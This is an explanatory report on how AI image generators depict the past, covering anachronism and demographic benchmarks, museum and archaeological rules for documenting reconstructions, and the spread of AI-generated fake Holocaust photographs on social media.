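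*severity = pictures containing the object / pictures for which GPT-4o had proposed it*

For example, the results for modern ironing equipment in the seventeenth century appear to come from a single prompt, a person ironing clothes, which gives ten pictures per model. SD3 put modern equipment in all ten, for a severity score of 10/10, or 1.0. FLUX.1 did so in seven (0.7) and SDXL in two (0.2). SD3 made 1,000 pictures for the century, so the formula gives a frequency of 1 percent. The published table has 0.25 percent, apparently because the researchers divided by the 4,000 pictures for four centuries.

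The name "severity" is misleading because the score measures how reliably an object appears, not how badly it distorts the scene. Modern clothing appeared in 29 of SD3's seventeenth-century pictures, far more than ironing equipment, but it scored only 0.032 because GPT-4o had proposed it for nearly every prompt. The high scores for irons and audio devices suggest that the activity in a prompt affected these models' pictures more than the date did, with "ironing" producing a modern iron whatever the century.

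SD3 made the most mistakes overall. The voting models detected at least one anachronism in 15 percent of its pictures of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries and in a quarter of those of the 1930s. FLUX.1 stayed at 12 to 13 percent across the centuries, and SDXL below 5 percent. SDXL's low rate may be partly due to its engravings, since a model that imitates old prints probably also copies the old objects in them.

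These rates are rough. On a sample of SD3's pictures, the automatic verdict matched the majority of human reviewers 75 percent of the time, more often than any of the three models did alone. But if the reviewers found anachronisms in about a fifth of the pictures, as the models did, a checker that always answered "no" would have agreed with them about 80 percent of the time. The reviewers were also online crowd workers rather than historians.

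The study's demographic results are the least well supported. Wikipedia often records who was at DoFaiR's named events, but no source records the race and gender of everyone who did an everyday activity such as cooking in the eighteenth century. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić therefore had GPT-4o estimate a plausible demographic mix for each activity and period, and measured how far the images differed from it. FLUX.1 drew too many men cooking, for instance, and too many women studying in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. GPT-4o's estimates of gender and continent were off by less than five percentage points on average for education, farming and work, where statistics existed, but the researchers had no such check for race.

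The researchers told GPT-4o to consider the whole world, so the comparison is useful for judging a model's pictures as a group but not individually. A model that sets every eighteenth-century harvest in Europe gives a lopsided view of the past, even though each picture could be accurate. The researchers offer the estimates as a reference point, not as the correct way to depict the past.

### Seeing a drone and knowing it is too early

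If vision-language models were good at spotting anachronisms, a developer could have one check every historical image before the user saw it. *AnachroBench* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of these models. The researchers collected photographs taken in eight countries between 1870 and 1929 and had a Gemini model insert into each an object that came into use after 1930, such as a drone, a golf cart or a traffic cone. Two reviewers had to agree that each edited picture looked realistic and was impossible for its period, and 1,600 of the 3,489 pictures passed. The correct answers therefore come from archive dates and human review instead of a language model's estimate.

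Each model answered two questions about every original photograph and its edited version. The perception question was whether the picture contained a particular object, such as a drone. The consistency question was whether the scene fitted a stated country and period. A model got credit for a question only if it answered correctly for both versions, so always giving the same answer scored zero. On average, the models scored 78.0 percent on perception and 32.8 percent on consistency.

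Some of the consistency errors arose because a model had missed the object altogether. To exclude these, Park and colleagues calculated a conditional score:

*conditional consistency = edited pictures judged inconsistent / edited pictures in which the model saw the object*

The average was still only 39.8 percent, but scores varied widely between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 92.2 percent and GPT-4o 73.8 percent. Llama 3.2 was the best at identifying objects in most countries, but it scored 22.8 percent. Human volunteers, who judged a smaller set, scored 88.9 percent.

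The perception question is easier because it names the object, so the model only has to look for it. The consistency question requires a model to pick out one revealing object among many ordinary ones, recall when that object came into use, and compare the date with the period. Models detected traffic cones in 92.8 percent of pairs but then rejected the scene only 20.1 percent of the time. For helicopters, the figures were 96.2 and 59.9 percent. A helicopter over a street in 1900 is harder to overlook than a cone, which looks like part of the street.

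Park and colleagues examined 84 difficult pairs in which all six models had seen the modern object but at least four had accepted the edited scene. When asked for their evidence, the models mentioned the object in 165 of 175 correct rejections but in only 28 of 329 mistaken acceptances. The team then added a note that named the object and said when it came into use. GPT-4o's score on these pairs rose from 10.7 to 92.9 percent, while Llama 3.2's stayed at 4.8 percent. Because the note both drew attention to the object and dated it, it is unclear whether GPT-4o had lacked the date or had never considered the object.

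This is a reason to use many narrow questions for automatic checking instead of a single broad one. *Synthetic History* already does this, and a developer could improve its method by including in each question the date the object came into use. The method can find only errors covered by its list of questions.

False alarms are the other difficulty. Park and colleagues made a control set by inserting objects that did belong to the period, and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93.5 percent of those scenes. At the measured rates, if it checked 1,000 generated pictures and 50 contained an anachronism, it would catch 46 of them but also flag about 62 pictures without one, so most of its warnings would be wrong. That may be good enough for choosing which pictures to review, but not for blocking them. Newer models than those in the study would probably do better.

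The inserted objects are also much more obvious than many real mistakes. A checker that catches drones could easily miss the Speaker's chair of 1779 in a scene from 1776, or an object that existed in 1910 but had not yet reached Korea. Park and colleagues left out cases that depend on when an object reached a particular country, because judging them would require expert historians.

A model shown an altered version of a famous picture may recognise the original and overlook the change. *Mandela-Bench: Multimodal Models Remember Canonical Images Instead of Seeing Them* (2026) tests for this by having models judge whether a historical photograph, painting or film still is real or fake. The models also answer a text-only question about whether a named person could have been at the event on that date. If a model answers that the person could not have been there but accepts a picture of them there,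 the fault lies in how it uses the picture, not in its knowledge of history.

### Missing knowledge or system design

Image generators can likewise draw the past wrongly because they lack the facts, or because nothing in their design applies the facts to the picture. The first problem requires better training or access to sources, while the second requires changes to the prompt rewriting, the checks and the order of the steps.

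For well-documented events, missing knowledge has become a weak explanation for inaccurate images. In *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery*, the historian Mark Humphries (2026) describes asking OpenAI's model to identify who made an anonymous sketchbook held by Yale's Beinecke Library, a task he thought impossible. The sketchbook records a journey from Montreal to Fort William and back in 1808, and has 34 pages of drawings, short captions and only three dates. Humphries had spent many hours over several years trying to identify the artist. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 22 minutes from publicly available sources. It also located a little-known document in a paper archive and correctly predicted that the document would prove its hypothesis.

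Humphries also had the model correct an 8,002-row transcription of a merchant's daybook against 353 images of the pages. The model checked quantities and prices against the book's subtotals and account totals. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 had done the same job less thoroughly.

A model that can do this can certainly establish who signed the Declaration of Independence. If a product built on such a model still draws the wrong men, the likeliest explanation is that nobody designed it to look them up, or that another instruction overrode what it found. DoFaiR contains early evidence for this. GPT-4o's knowledge was good enough in 2024 to help DALL-E 3 when someone put it into the prompt, and under the "diverse groups" wording it raised racial accuracy above the level without any intervention. (Under the other wording it recovered only about half of what the intervention had cost.)

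One sketchbook is a narrow test, however, and an image model may draw something wrongly even when it has the right information. SDXL kept producing engravings after the researchers had asked for photographs, and DALL-E 3 made many mistakes even when its prompt contained the correct facts. An image model's training data may also include too few pictures of a seventeenth-century iron for it to draw one, even if the language model paired with it could describe the object perfectly.

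Current image models follow instructions much better than earlier ones, but the tests of them measure something broader than historical fidelity. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on 1,000 prompts. A judge model, trained on the ratings of art-school graduates, marked each aspect of a picture as 0 for a clear defect, 60 for a pass or 100 for excellence. On the Chinese prompts, GPT Image 2 came first for "real-world fidelity" with an average of 57.4, slightly below a pass, and Nano Banana Pro scored 54.1. But this category also covers the drawing of animals and everyday objects, which every model did badly, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model depicts the past inaccurately.

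*False Claims, Credible Images* (2026) comes closer to separating the effects of a generator's knowledge from those of its design, by testing whether image generators can judge if a claim is true. Nano Banana 2 answers in text, while GPT-Image-2 has to answer with an image, for example of a symbol or a label. NewsGuard found that Nano Banana Pro illustrated every false claim it was given. If a generator can identify a claim as false but still illustrates it on request as if it were true, it needs, rather than more knowledge, a step in which its judgement affects the picture.

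*What Gets Lost When Memory Becomes Media?* (2026) describes a system that turns recorded oral histories into images. Before the system writes any image prompt, a language model called the "Fact Guard Agent" compares the planned scenes with the transcript. It flags unsupported claims, changed countries, invented family roles and "era drift", and lists the corrections needed before it approves a scene. Its instructions allow "minor visual reconstruction" within the broad facts of the testimony, because speakers often leave out visual details that the system then has to invent, such as the curtains in a kitchen.

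## The rules museums and archaeologists apply to reconstructions

Archaeologists and museum staff had to decide how much to invent, and how to disclose it, long before image generators existed. From the mid-1990s, scholars who used computer models of lost buildings began to worry that the models were too convincing. Denard (2012) explains in *A New Introduction to the London Charter* that readers can check a written argument because its steps and footnotes are on the page. A finished image shows the conclusion without the steps, so a wall copied from an excavation looks as solid as one that somebody guessed. Better graphics made this problem worse, and some scholars came to suspect that pursuing photorealism was taking them further from knowledge they could account for.

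Beacham's *Concerning the Paradox of Paradata* (2011) reports that 50 delegates met in London for two days in February 2006 to discuss the problem, and that a smaller group drafted the London Charter on the third day. The current version, 2.1, dates from February 2009. Its main aim, according to the *Preamble*, is for users to be able to distinguish evidence from hypothesis and see how probable each hypothesis is.

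The first draft of the London Charter covered only 3D models. At a 2007 meeting in Brighton, its advisory board extended it to entertainment that reconstructs or evokes heritage, because films and games shape what people believe about the past even when they are wrong. The charter still leaves out contemporary art, fashion and design. Its *Glossary* defines computer-based visualisation as representing information visually with the aid of computers, which is broad enough to include image generators. A teacher's slide of the signing of the Declaration of Independence would fall under these rules, but an openly anachronistic cartoon of the delegates probably would not.

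### The six principles

The London Charter's *The Principles* lists six:

1. Implementation: the rules apply wherever people use computer images to research or present heritage, and each field should write its own detailed guidelines.
2. Aims and methods: people should normally use a computer image only when it is the best available method for their purpose.
3. Research sources: makers should identify and evaluate their sources in a structured way, and document how they did it.
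4. Documentation: makers should publish enough information for others to understand and judge the result.
5. Sustainability: makers should plan how to preserve both the images and the documentation.
6. Access: makers should plan their work so that it benefits the study and understanding of heritage as much as possible, for example by showing sites that no longer exist.

Documentation is the main thing that separates a reconstruction from an ordinary illustration. Under Principle 4 of the London Charter, makers should state whether an image shows something as it survives today, a restoration based on evidence, or a hypothetical reconstruction, and how uncertain it is. They should also publish a complete list of sources and their paradata, the record of the interpretive decisions they made.

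Paradata is the record of how the makers got from the sources to the image. Drew Baker of King's College London proposed the word during a project that began in 2005, because much of the reasoning behind 3D models was being lost. Metadata might give a model's date and file format, while paradata would record why the modeller chose a shallow roof, which excavation report suggested it, and why a steeper roof seemed less likely.

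The amount of paradata needed depends on what the image is for. Denard suggests that a minimal record may be enough for a rough model that only shows how large a building might have been. A detailed reconstruction that supports a scholarly argument needs meticulous notes.

### What archaeologists added

The London Charter applies to all cultural heritage, so archaeologists wrote more specific rules, the Seville Principles. The International Council on Monuments and Sites (ICOMOS, 2017) endorsed them in December 2017 and encouraged its committees to use them. It did not adopt them as official doctrine, a status it gave to four other texts at the same assembly.

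*The Principles of the Seville Charter* (Lopez-Menchero and Grande, 2018) sets out an earlier version of the text, which has eight principles. One is that viewers should always be able to tell what is authentic from what is not. Another, on historical rigour, is that a reconstruction should include periods of decline as well as splendour, buildings in varying states of repair, and people of different sizes and weights instead of "people who look like models". Showing city after city without inhabitants is "an historical falsehood". Image generators are prone to several of these faults because many users ask for an attractive picture.

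Compliance with these rules is voluntary. *Project to Operationalize the Seville Principles* (Frischer and Bendicho, 2025) proposes an oversight committee, a project register and peer review, with a seal for reconstructions that pass. The seal would help the public distinguish source-based reconstructions from artistic or speculative ones.

The Venice Charter of 1964, which governs the restoration of real monuments, is much stricter. Its Article 9 says that restoration "must stop at the point where conjecture begins", and that any essential work beyond that point must be visibly distinct. This caution makes sense because a mistaken restoration can damage the only original. A digital model leaves the ruin untouched, so the London Charter and the Seville Principles can allow conjecture as long as the makers disclose it. The Venice rule would forbid most pictures of historical scenes if it applied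 to them, because they contain at least one face that nobody recorded.

### A Roman house, element by element

Suppose archaeologists have excavated a Roman town house and want to show it to visitors with a family at dinner. (The house is hypothetical.) They could grade its contents like this:

| Element | Evidence | Grade | Way of showing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-floor walls | Excavated foundations and fallen masonry | Documented | Solid, in natural colours |
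| Red dining-room wall | Painted plaster found on the floor | Documented | Solid, in natural colours |
| Upper floor | The base of a staircase | Inferred | Semi-transparent |
| Angle of the roof | Better-preserved houses nearby | Inferred | Two versions, shallow and steep |
| The family's clothes | Carvings on local tombstones | Inferred | Caption |
| The family's faces and dinner | None | Invented | Outline figures and caption |

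A single object can have several grades. For example, if excavators found a building's roof tiles, the roof's material is documented even if its angle is inferred. Grading the whole roof as "inferred" would hide this difference.

Cazzaro's doctoral thesis on digital reconstructions lists several ways to show such grades, including less sharp lines, transparency, wireframes, and a schematic drawing laid over a photorealistic one. Colour coding replaces the natural colours with a scale from certain to uncertain. *An Integrated and Open-Access Plugin for Uncertainty Assessment* (Apollonio, Fallavollita and Foschi, 2025) presents a tool with seven levels, which allows much finer distinctions than the three grades in the table. But a house in seven false colours no longer looks like a place where anyone lived, so visitors would probably need a version in natural colours beside it. Cazzaro also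 notes that the field has no uniform terms or scale, so visitors have to learn a new key for each project.

Alternative versions of a reconstruction show uncertainty without strange colours. Lopez-Menchero and Grande recommend them only when the evidence supports each version equally well; otherwise, the makers should show only the main hypothesis. This limits the number of versions, since three possible roofs and two possible upper floors would make six houses. Captions take less work to make and can explain the reasons for a choice, but they are the easiest part to lose when somebody copies the image.

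Apollonio et al. (2024) propose adding a single number for the average uncertainty of a whole model. A simple version of the idea gives documented elements a grade of 0, inferred ones 1 and invented ones 2, then weights each element by its size:

*average uncertainty = sum of (volume × grade) / total volume*

Suppose a house has 60 cubic metres of documented walls scored 0, 39 of inferred upper floor and roof scored 1, and one of invented people and food scored 2. The average is (0 + 39 + 2) / 100, or 0.41. The people and food add only 0.02, although visitors will probably look at them first. Giving them fifty times more weight would raise the average to 139/149, or 0.93, but no evidence from the excavation can settle whether fifty is the right factor. Apollonio et al. accept that reconstruction always involves some subjectivity and want a reproducible way to report it. The average is useful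 for comparing models that use the same weights, but visitors can't use it to decide whether to believe in the red wall.

### One prompt and the six principles

Someone who types "the signing of the Declaration of Independence" into a chatbot leaves it nearly all the decisions that an archaeologist makes one at a time. The London Charter's six principles show which of these decisions a generator can handle.

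An AI image generator can give anyone with a phone a picture of a scene that no camera recorded, and change the viewpoint on request. Whether this helps people understand the event depends on the picture's accuracy.

A chatbot can also partly meet the principle on aims and methods. It can ask what the picture is for, choose a painted style over a photographic one, or recommend an existing portrait. An image model on its own can't recommend a portrait, because it can only respond to a prompt by generating an image.

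To follow the principle on sources, a language model needs to retrieve them. With a search tool, it could find the journal of the Continental Congress and surviving portraits of the delegates. It could also judge its sources, for instance by noting that Benjamin Rush wrote his account of the signing decades later.

Documentation requires a provenance record with much more detail than an "AI-generated" label. Developers could attach the original prompt, the rewritten prompt, the sources found and a graded list of the picture's contents. A caption for ordinary users might read: "This is an AI-generated picture in the style of a painting. The date and the signers' names are documented. Who was present that day is partly inferred. The expressions, poses and light are invented." This caption would satisfy much of Principle 4.

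Sustainability requires developers to keep the picture together with that record. The prompt alone is not enough, because nobody can recreate the same picture from it, especially after a company has retired the model.

Under *Principle 1* of the London Charter, commercial organisations as well as universities should write guidelines suited to their work, weighing the cost against the value of a more trustworthy product. An AI company's staff could do this for historical images, but their image generator could not do it for them.

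A generator can't fully meet two of the documentation requirements even with these tools. The first is the complete list of sources. *Principle 3* of the London Charter counts anything "directly influencing" the image as a source, which would include the training pictures. Training blends the influence of a vast number of pictures, so a developer can't list every portrait, advertisement and film still that affected the depiction of John Hancock's coat.

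An AI-generated image can't have full paradata, meaning a record of the reasoning behind each choice in a reconstruction. A language model can log its own instructions to the image model, such as "about fifty men, green baize on the tables". The image model then adds thousands of further details, and there is no reason behind any of them to record. If a user later asks why one delegate is frowning, the chatbot can write a plausible explanation, but it would also be invented.

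Human modellers don't fully meet this standard either. Denard admits that they make countless choices by "instinct" and that nobody can record them all. But a modeller who chose a roof angle can usually recall why, and can change it without altering the people in the scene, whereas an AI generator asked to move one chair may also redraw the people around it.

### Magic and silence

Richard Beacham's essay takes its subtitle from Blanche DuBois in *A Streetcar Named Desire*, who wants magic instead of realism and admits that she tells "what ought to be truth". Many museum visitors may feel the same, because they came to see Rome and a half-transparent upper floor reminds them that they are looking at a computer model.

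Beacham, a co-chair of the London Charter initiative, has some sympathy with this but thinks that magic makes paradata more necessary. He quotes Seneca on stage machinery that astonishes the ignorant and Cicero on how sights can captivate even people with "educated eyes". He also warns that scholars who launch models with media hype risk discrediting the whole method. Yet he defends "imaginative leaps in the dark", as long as they show where fact ends and hypothesis begins, because historians rarely have all the evidence they need and a gap in the evidence does not mean that nothing was there. Denard similarly argues that documentation gives modellers more freedom, since others can then judge even a very speculative model on its own terms.

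Neither essay includes visitor research on whether caveats spoil the experience. Museums can partly meet the objection by letting visitors see the complete scene first and switch on the grades afterwards. This works in an exhibition, where the museum controls the screen, but much less well for a picture on social media.

Historians of people who left few records raise a more serious objection to a strict rule on evidence. In *Silencing the Past* (1995), the Haitian anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot argued that silences enter history at four points: when people create sources, when they assemble archives, when they write narratives, and when they decide which events matter. Slaveholders kept ledgers, for instance, while enslaved people seldom had the chance to leave their own accounts. A generator that drew only what the documents support would reproduce this imbalance, because it could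 show the slaveholder as an individual but not the people listed in the ledger.

Saidiya Hartman, a scholar of slavery, coined the term "critical fabulation" for one response to gaps in the archive. Her essay "Venus in Two Acts" (2008) concerns a girl who died on a slave ship and left little more than a name in the records of the legal case against the captain. Hartman exposes how little the archive kept by imagining what might have happened and making clear to readers that she is imagining it. She stops short of telling a consoling story about the girl's friendship with another captive.

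Critical fabulation is compatible with the London Charter, which allows speculation if makers disclose it, but not with the Venice Charter's rule that restoration must stop where conjecture begins. It is harder to practise in pictures than in prose because a writer can use "might have" in every sentence, whereas a photorealistic image has no equivalent. An artist would need to signal uncertainty in another way, such as leaving a face unfinished or showing several incompatible versions of the same scene. Image generators usually produce a single polished picture, which hides the gaps in the historical record that Hartman wants readers to notice.

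The method also does not justify ignoring existing evidence. For example, it would not justify the AI images of the botanist Elisabeth Schiemann, because photographs of her survive.

### When accuracy requires a more diverse scene

Traditional history painting is an unreliable guide to who was present at the events it depicts. Principle 3 of the London Charter says makers of reconstructions should consider how ideological, social, religious and aesthetic factors may have affected visual sources. Patrons who paid for large paintings often wanted to see themselves and their heroes, and had little reason to pay for portraits of the servants. An image model trained on such paintings can leave out the same people.

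Correcting a familiar picture of the past may mean adding diversity. Everyone who signed the Declaration of Independence was a white man, so an image of the signers should show only white men. But if the user asks for the street outside, then based on the evidence, the image should include women, children, and free and enslaved Black Philadelphians, not just white gentlemen. The Seville Principles apply the same reasoning to age and decay, since a Roman street full of handsome young adults and fresh paint is also inaccurate.

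The variety here comes from evidence about a particular place and date, unlike the diversity intervention that Google apparently used for Gemini. It can differ even between adjoining spaces. The maker should be able to cite a source for it, such as a tax list or a burial ground. If the source gives only rough proportions, the maker is inferring the crowd's overall mix and inventing each individual.

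Museums also recognise some evidence that a search of documents would miss. The code of ethics that the International Council of Museums adopted in June 2026 accepts traditional knowledge and belief systems, alongside academic disciplines, as grounds for the information museums present (ICOM, 2026). It also requires free, prior and informed consent before museums use Indigenous heritage or traditional knowledge in their activities. A scene of Indigenous life could therefore match every published source and still break the code if nobody consulted the community.

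### What professional bodies now advise about AI

The American Historical Association (2025) has published principles for AI in history education, which its council approved in July 2025. In *AI w edukacji historycznej*, Ruchniewicz calls them the first such document from a major professional association. The association rejects blanket bans as impractical and accepts that generative AI can be useful in the classroom, but warns that it creates "a false sense of certainty". Image models can produce strikingly clear pictures of moments that never happened, and chatbots can simulate conversations with historical figures. A good history class, by contrast, teaches students to work within the gaps and silences of the record.

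Under a sample policy in the same document, students may use an AI-generated historical image in a paper or presentation if they mark it clearly, discuss how they made it, and do not share it beyond the classroom. The first two conditions are a simple form of the London Charter's documentation principle. The third addresses the risk that the picture will lose its label, though it is difficult to enforce once a student has the file. The association offers the policy as a starting point, so teachers and departments can set different rules.

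Some of the document's claims about what AI can do quickly became outdated. It states that AI cannot surprise historians with new arguments or unpublished materials, but GPT-6.2 Astra has since done so with the anonymous sketchbook at Yale. This weakens the argument that AI is useless for original research. The warning about false certainty still applies, because a model that can find better evidence can also produce a more persuasive picture of whatever the evidence leaves out. In 2025, the American Historical Association set up its *Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence in History Research and Publications* for a two-year term to propose guidelines or standards for scholars and publishers.

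ICOM's code has more force than any of the charters, because accepting it is a condition of membership and the organisation's executive board enforces it. Museums should "make every effort" to present an accurate historical record when they teach with digital technologies, and staff should consider how such technologies can spread false information. The code never mentions AI by name. Museums must mark all replicas and digital copies "clearly and permanently" as facsimiles, but it is unclear whether this rule covers a generated scene of a Roman dinner, which copies no particular original. The general duty of accuracy would still apply.

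The code binds ICOM's members and serves only as a reference point for everyone else. A museum could write its standards into a contract with an AI supplier, but it has no such power over a company whose chatbot draws Roman dinners for the public. (Holocaust memorials have made demands of their own about fabricated photographs.)

More specific guidance for museums is planned. AVICOM (2026), ICOM's committee for audiovisual and new technologies, reports that a resolution passed in Dubai in 2025 recommends a working group on digital ethics and AI to develop shared tools and guidance. ICOM and UNESCO have also launched a joint initiative to promote ethical guidance on AI in museums. Their survey of how museums use AI, open to institutions of every type and size, ran until 21 July 2026 and will inform a joint report.

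## Invented photographs of Nazi concentration camps

The Auschwitz Memorial, the museum on the site of the camp, posts short biographies of victims on Facebook every day, often with a photograph. In late April and early May 2025, other pages began posting similar biographies with AI-generated portraits. EDMO's *Holocaust for Sale* (2025), an investigation by the fact-checking outlet Provereno, found nearly a dozen such pages. Many of the names came from the database of Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust remembrance centre, but the dates, places and circumstances of death were mostly fictional. Several posts showed different faces for a woman named Bluma Kestenberg, supposedly born in Kraków in 1928, but the database has only two women of that name, born in 1889 and 1909.

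The Memorial protested on 22 May 2025. According to Jewish News' *Disgust at fake AI Holocaust victim images on social media*, it called the pictures "a profound act of disrespect" and reported two pages to Meta, Facebook's owner. Meta replied that the posts did not violate its policies. By the end of the year, some sites were posting such content once a minute, the historian Iris Groschek of the Hamburg memorials told AFP in CBS News' *As world marks International Holocaust Remembrance Day* (2026). ("AI slop" is low-quality AI-generated material that people post in bulk.)

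### A portrait and a violinist

The Nazis deported Helena Waterman-de Jong, a Dutch Jewish woman, to Auschwitz in 1942. The Auschwitz Memorial posted a grainy photograph of her. A Facebook page called "90's History" then posted a reworded version of her biography with a polished AI portrait instead of the photograph. The same page posted an invented birthday scene with a cake for Léon Gorfinkel, a French Jewish child who was also a victim of Auschwitz.

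Waterman-de Jong's face is documented, but the page replaced it with an invented one. By contrast, a museum that draws the family from an excavated Roman house has to invent their faces, because nobody knows what they looked like. The accurate part of the post makes the deception worse, because a reader who looks up Waterman-de Jong's name will find that she existed and may trust the portrait more.

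A black-and-white picture of an emaciated man playing the violin in a camp appeared in early July 2025. The captions named him as "Henek" and said that guards at Auschwitz forced him to play in 1943 while prisoners walked to the gas chamber. They also said that a girl, aged 13 in some versions and 16 in others, thanked him for the last music she would hear. One Facebook page's post was shared more than 12,000 times, according to EBU Spotlight's *Auschwitz Memorial steps in over viral AI photo of violinist*. Two detection tools rated the picture as probably AI-generated, and the violin seemed to have only three strings.

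The Memorial mainly pointed to problems in the story. "Henek" is a misspelling of a Polish nickname, and the captions gave no surname, although the man was supposedly a known musician who survived. The camp orchestras mainly played as columns of prisoners marched to and from work, not as people went to their deaths. The men's orchestra played in the men's camp, where a girl was very unlikely to walk past.

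A better image model would draw the violin's fourth string but would not correct the story. The actor Michael Rapaport, who had shared the picture, apologised and added that it "could have been real". The Memorial's objections make that doubtful. Even a generated picture of an orchestra playing at the right time and place would be false as a photograph, because no camera took it. Another user wrote that it did not matter whether the picture was real, because it countered the trivialisation of the Holocaust. By January 2026, Digital Journal was describing the fake violinist as a Czech called "Hank".

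### Who makes the pictures

Most of the creators whom journalists have traced make the images for money. A BBC investigation in August 2025 traced many of the images to a network of creators in Pakistan and found similar accounts in India, Vietnam, Thailand and Nigeria. They were exploiting Meta's invitation-only content monetisation programme, which pays for views and reactions.

A content farm, which produces posts in bulk for income, first needs a page with followers. Some creators buy or rent one, and others apparently hack one. The page "90's History" belonged to the Tennessee State Fire Marshal's Office until March 2024. Another page still had the name of a pub in north-east England. The creator can then ask a chatbot for emotive historical events, have AI write the text and make the picture, and share the result in history groups.

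Provereno cites an estimate that a post earns about $0.0065 for each like, comment or share. At that rate, one post about Holocaust victims, which drew nearly 12,000 reactions, would have earned about $77. *AI-Slop schreibt Geschichte* (Possin, 2026), an analysis of 100 Facebook posts written for the Neuengamme memorial, reports that the median post had 115 likes and a handful of comments and shares, which would earn about 80 cents. Such low earnings explain why some pages post up to 50 times a day. One Pakistani creator told the BBC that Western views were worth about eight times as much as Asian ones. He said he made no Holocaust images, and he did not know the word "Holocaust" when the reporters first asked.

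The memorials also blame people who want to revise history. Jens-Christian Wagner, who directs the foundation for the Buchenwald and Mittelbau-Dora memorials, points to pictures of seemingly "well-fed prisoners" that suggest the camps were not so bad. Initiative kulturelle Integration (2025) describes a video in which the Auschwitz doctor Josef Mengele calls himself a monster. The video focuses on his personal drama and leaves his crimes and ideology vague.

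The evidence for this second motive is thinner, partly because viewers can seldom tell from a picture what its maker intended. An image model might draw healthy prisoners because most people in its training pictures are healthy. The motives can also overlap. *Meta Caught Paying Nazis to Post on Facebook* (Landymore, 2026) reports on an investigation that found Meta paying prominent neo-Nazi accounts through its invitation-only programme.

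### The open letter of January 2026

On 13 January 2026, German memorials and archives published an open letter to social media platform operators. The Network Digital History and Memory drafted it at the request of memorials affected by the fakes, according to the Dachau Concentration Camp Memorial Site's *Consistent Action Against AI-generated Holocaust Distortions on Social Media Platforms* (2026). The first signatories included Bergen-Belsen, Buchenwald, the Arolsen Archives and the Jewish Museum Berlin.

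GedenkstättenForum's letter *Konsequentes Vorgehen gegen KI-generierte Holocaust-Verfälschungen auf Social Media-Plattformen* (2026) argues that platforms' algorithms favour emotional posts whether or not they are true, which rewards both content farms and revisionists. Invented scenes then change what users expect the past to look like, and users begin to doubt authentic documents. The English version accuses the posts of "minimising and trivialising" history. Where it has "trivialising", the German original has "Verkitschung", which means turning history into kitsch.

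The letter makes five demands of platforms:

1. Act against AI content that distorts history without waiting for users to report it.
2. Let users report such content as misinformation.
3. Exclude accounts that spread it from every monetisation programme.
4. Label all AI-generated content, and remove it if it breaks the labelling rule.
5. Work with memorials, archives and experts to improve the detection of misinformation about the Holocaust.

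The third demand would remove a content farm's reason to post without requiring platforms to delete anything. It would do little to stop deniers, who would post without being paid. The first demand is harder to apply because the letter does not define distortion. A labelled picture of an invented camp scene would satisfy the fourth demand, but a platform might still have to act against it under the first.

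None of the demands concerns the companies that make image generators, and the signatories say that they do not oppose AI in education.

### Five separate harms

The letter and the complaints around it combine several harms that call for different remedies. The simplest is false detail, which better research could fix. One widely shared post showed a girl on a tricycle and identified her as Hannelore Kaufmann, a 13-year-old from Berlin who died in Auschwitz. CP24's *‘Incredibly offensive’: Holocaust AI fakes spark alarm* (2025) reports that Yad Vashem's records list a girl of that name who lived in western Germany and died in Sobibor.

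The posts would still be sentimental if they were better researched. The post added that Hannelore loved her tricycle, but Pawel Sawicki, the Auschwitz Memorial's spokesman, notes that historians generally know nothing about these victims' lives. Possin found solidarity among prisoners in 33 percent of the posts and grateful prisoners with their liberators in 28 percent. Only 18 percent focused on the perpetrators. He concludes that the posts romanticise the Holocaust more than they play it down. Prisoners did help one another, so each scene might be plausible, but the selection distorts history by making rescue and kindness look typical of places where the Nazis murdered people on a vast scale.

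Other depictions make conditions in the camps look milder than they were. A TikTok video that supposedly showed life as a prisoner in Auschwitz had rosy-faced inmates and fairly comfortable bunks, and more than 74,000 people liked it. Sofia Thornblad, a museum curator in Tulsa, called it "fantasy-land Auschwitz". Only 11 percent of the posts in Possin's sample showed dead or badly injured prisoners, which he suggests could reflect either respect for the dead or platforms' rules on violence. Safety filters in image generators could have the same effect if they allow pictures of a camp but block corpses, because a more accurate picture might then break the rules.

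Invented photographs insult victims even when no mistake is involved. Guards took Chajka Brander's photographs from her and shot her father in front of her. The survivor, aged 100, no longer remembers his face. Her granddaughter told AFP that the fakes almost seem to mock such losses. Some of the people misrepresented are still alive. *Australian Holocaust survivors turned into AI clickbait* (Summers, 2026) reports that Peter Kraus, a retired doctor in Queensland, found a post with a false childhood portrait of him and a false account of his deportation to Auschwitz. His train never reached Auschwitz because a bombed bridge forced it to divert. Even if a label told readers that the portrait was artificial, a stranger would still be using his life to make money.

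The last harm is to real photographs. Only a handful of genuine wartime pictures from inside Auschwitz exist, and Sawicki told the BBC that people had begun to dismiss photographs on the Memorial's own page as AI-generated. Groschek considers this kind of damage far more dangerous than the outrage over invented victims, because it opens the door to denial. So far the evidence consists of such comments, not a measurement of how many people have become more suspicious. (Experiments on false memory have tested other effects of fabricated pictures.)

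### What changed after the letter

Groschek said in late January 2026 that no American platform had answered the letter. TikTok replied that it wanted to exclude the accounts from monetisation and introduce automated verification. Amateur Photographer's *Historians alarmed by fake AI Holocaust photos on Facebook* (2026) reports that Meta later told German television that it had deleted some reported accounts for "unauthentic behaviour" and that AI content was technically hard to detect. Meta had responded similarly to the BBC in 2025, when it removed pages for impersonation and for trading in pages but maintained that the pictures themselves broke no rule. A content farm can therefore post the same pictures again from a page that hasn't broken those other rules.

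Wolfram Weimer, Germany's state minister for culture, backed the memorials within days. He supported labelling AI-generated images and removing them "where necessary", Rinke and Mackenzie reported for Reuters. He also said nobody should profit from them, and reminded platforms of their duties under the EU's Digital Services Act.

By the summer, Meta had labelled only 34 percent of the posts in Possin's sample, including 52 percent of the still pictures and 16 percent of the videos. Users had pointed out the use of AI under one post in five. Possin collected the posts by searching and by following Facebook's recommendations, so the figures may not hold for Facebook as a whole, but they do show that the fourth demand was far from met. With so many posts unlabelled, a missing label is little evidence that a picture or video is real.

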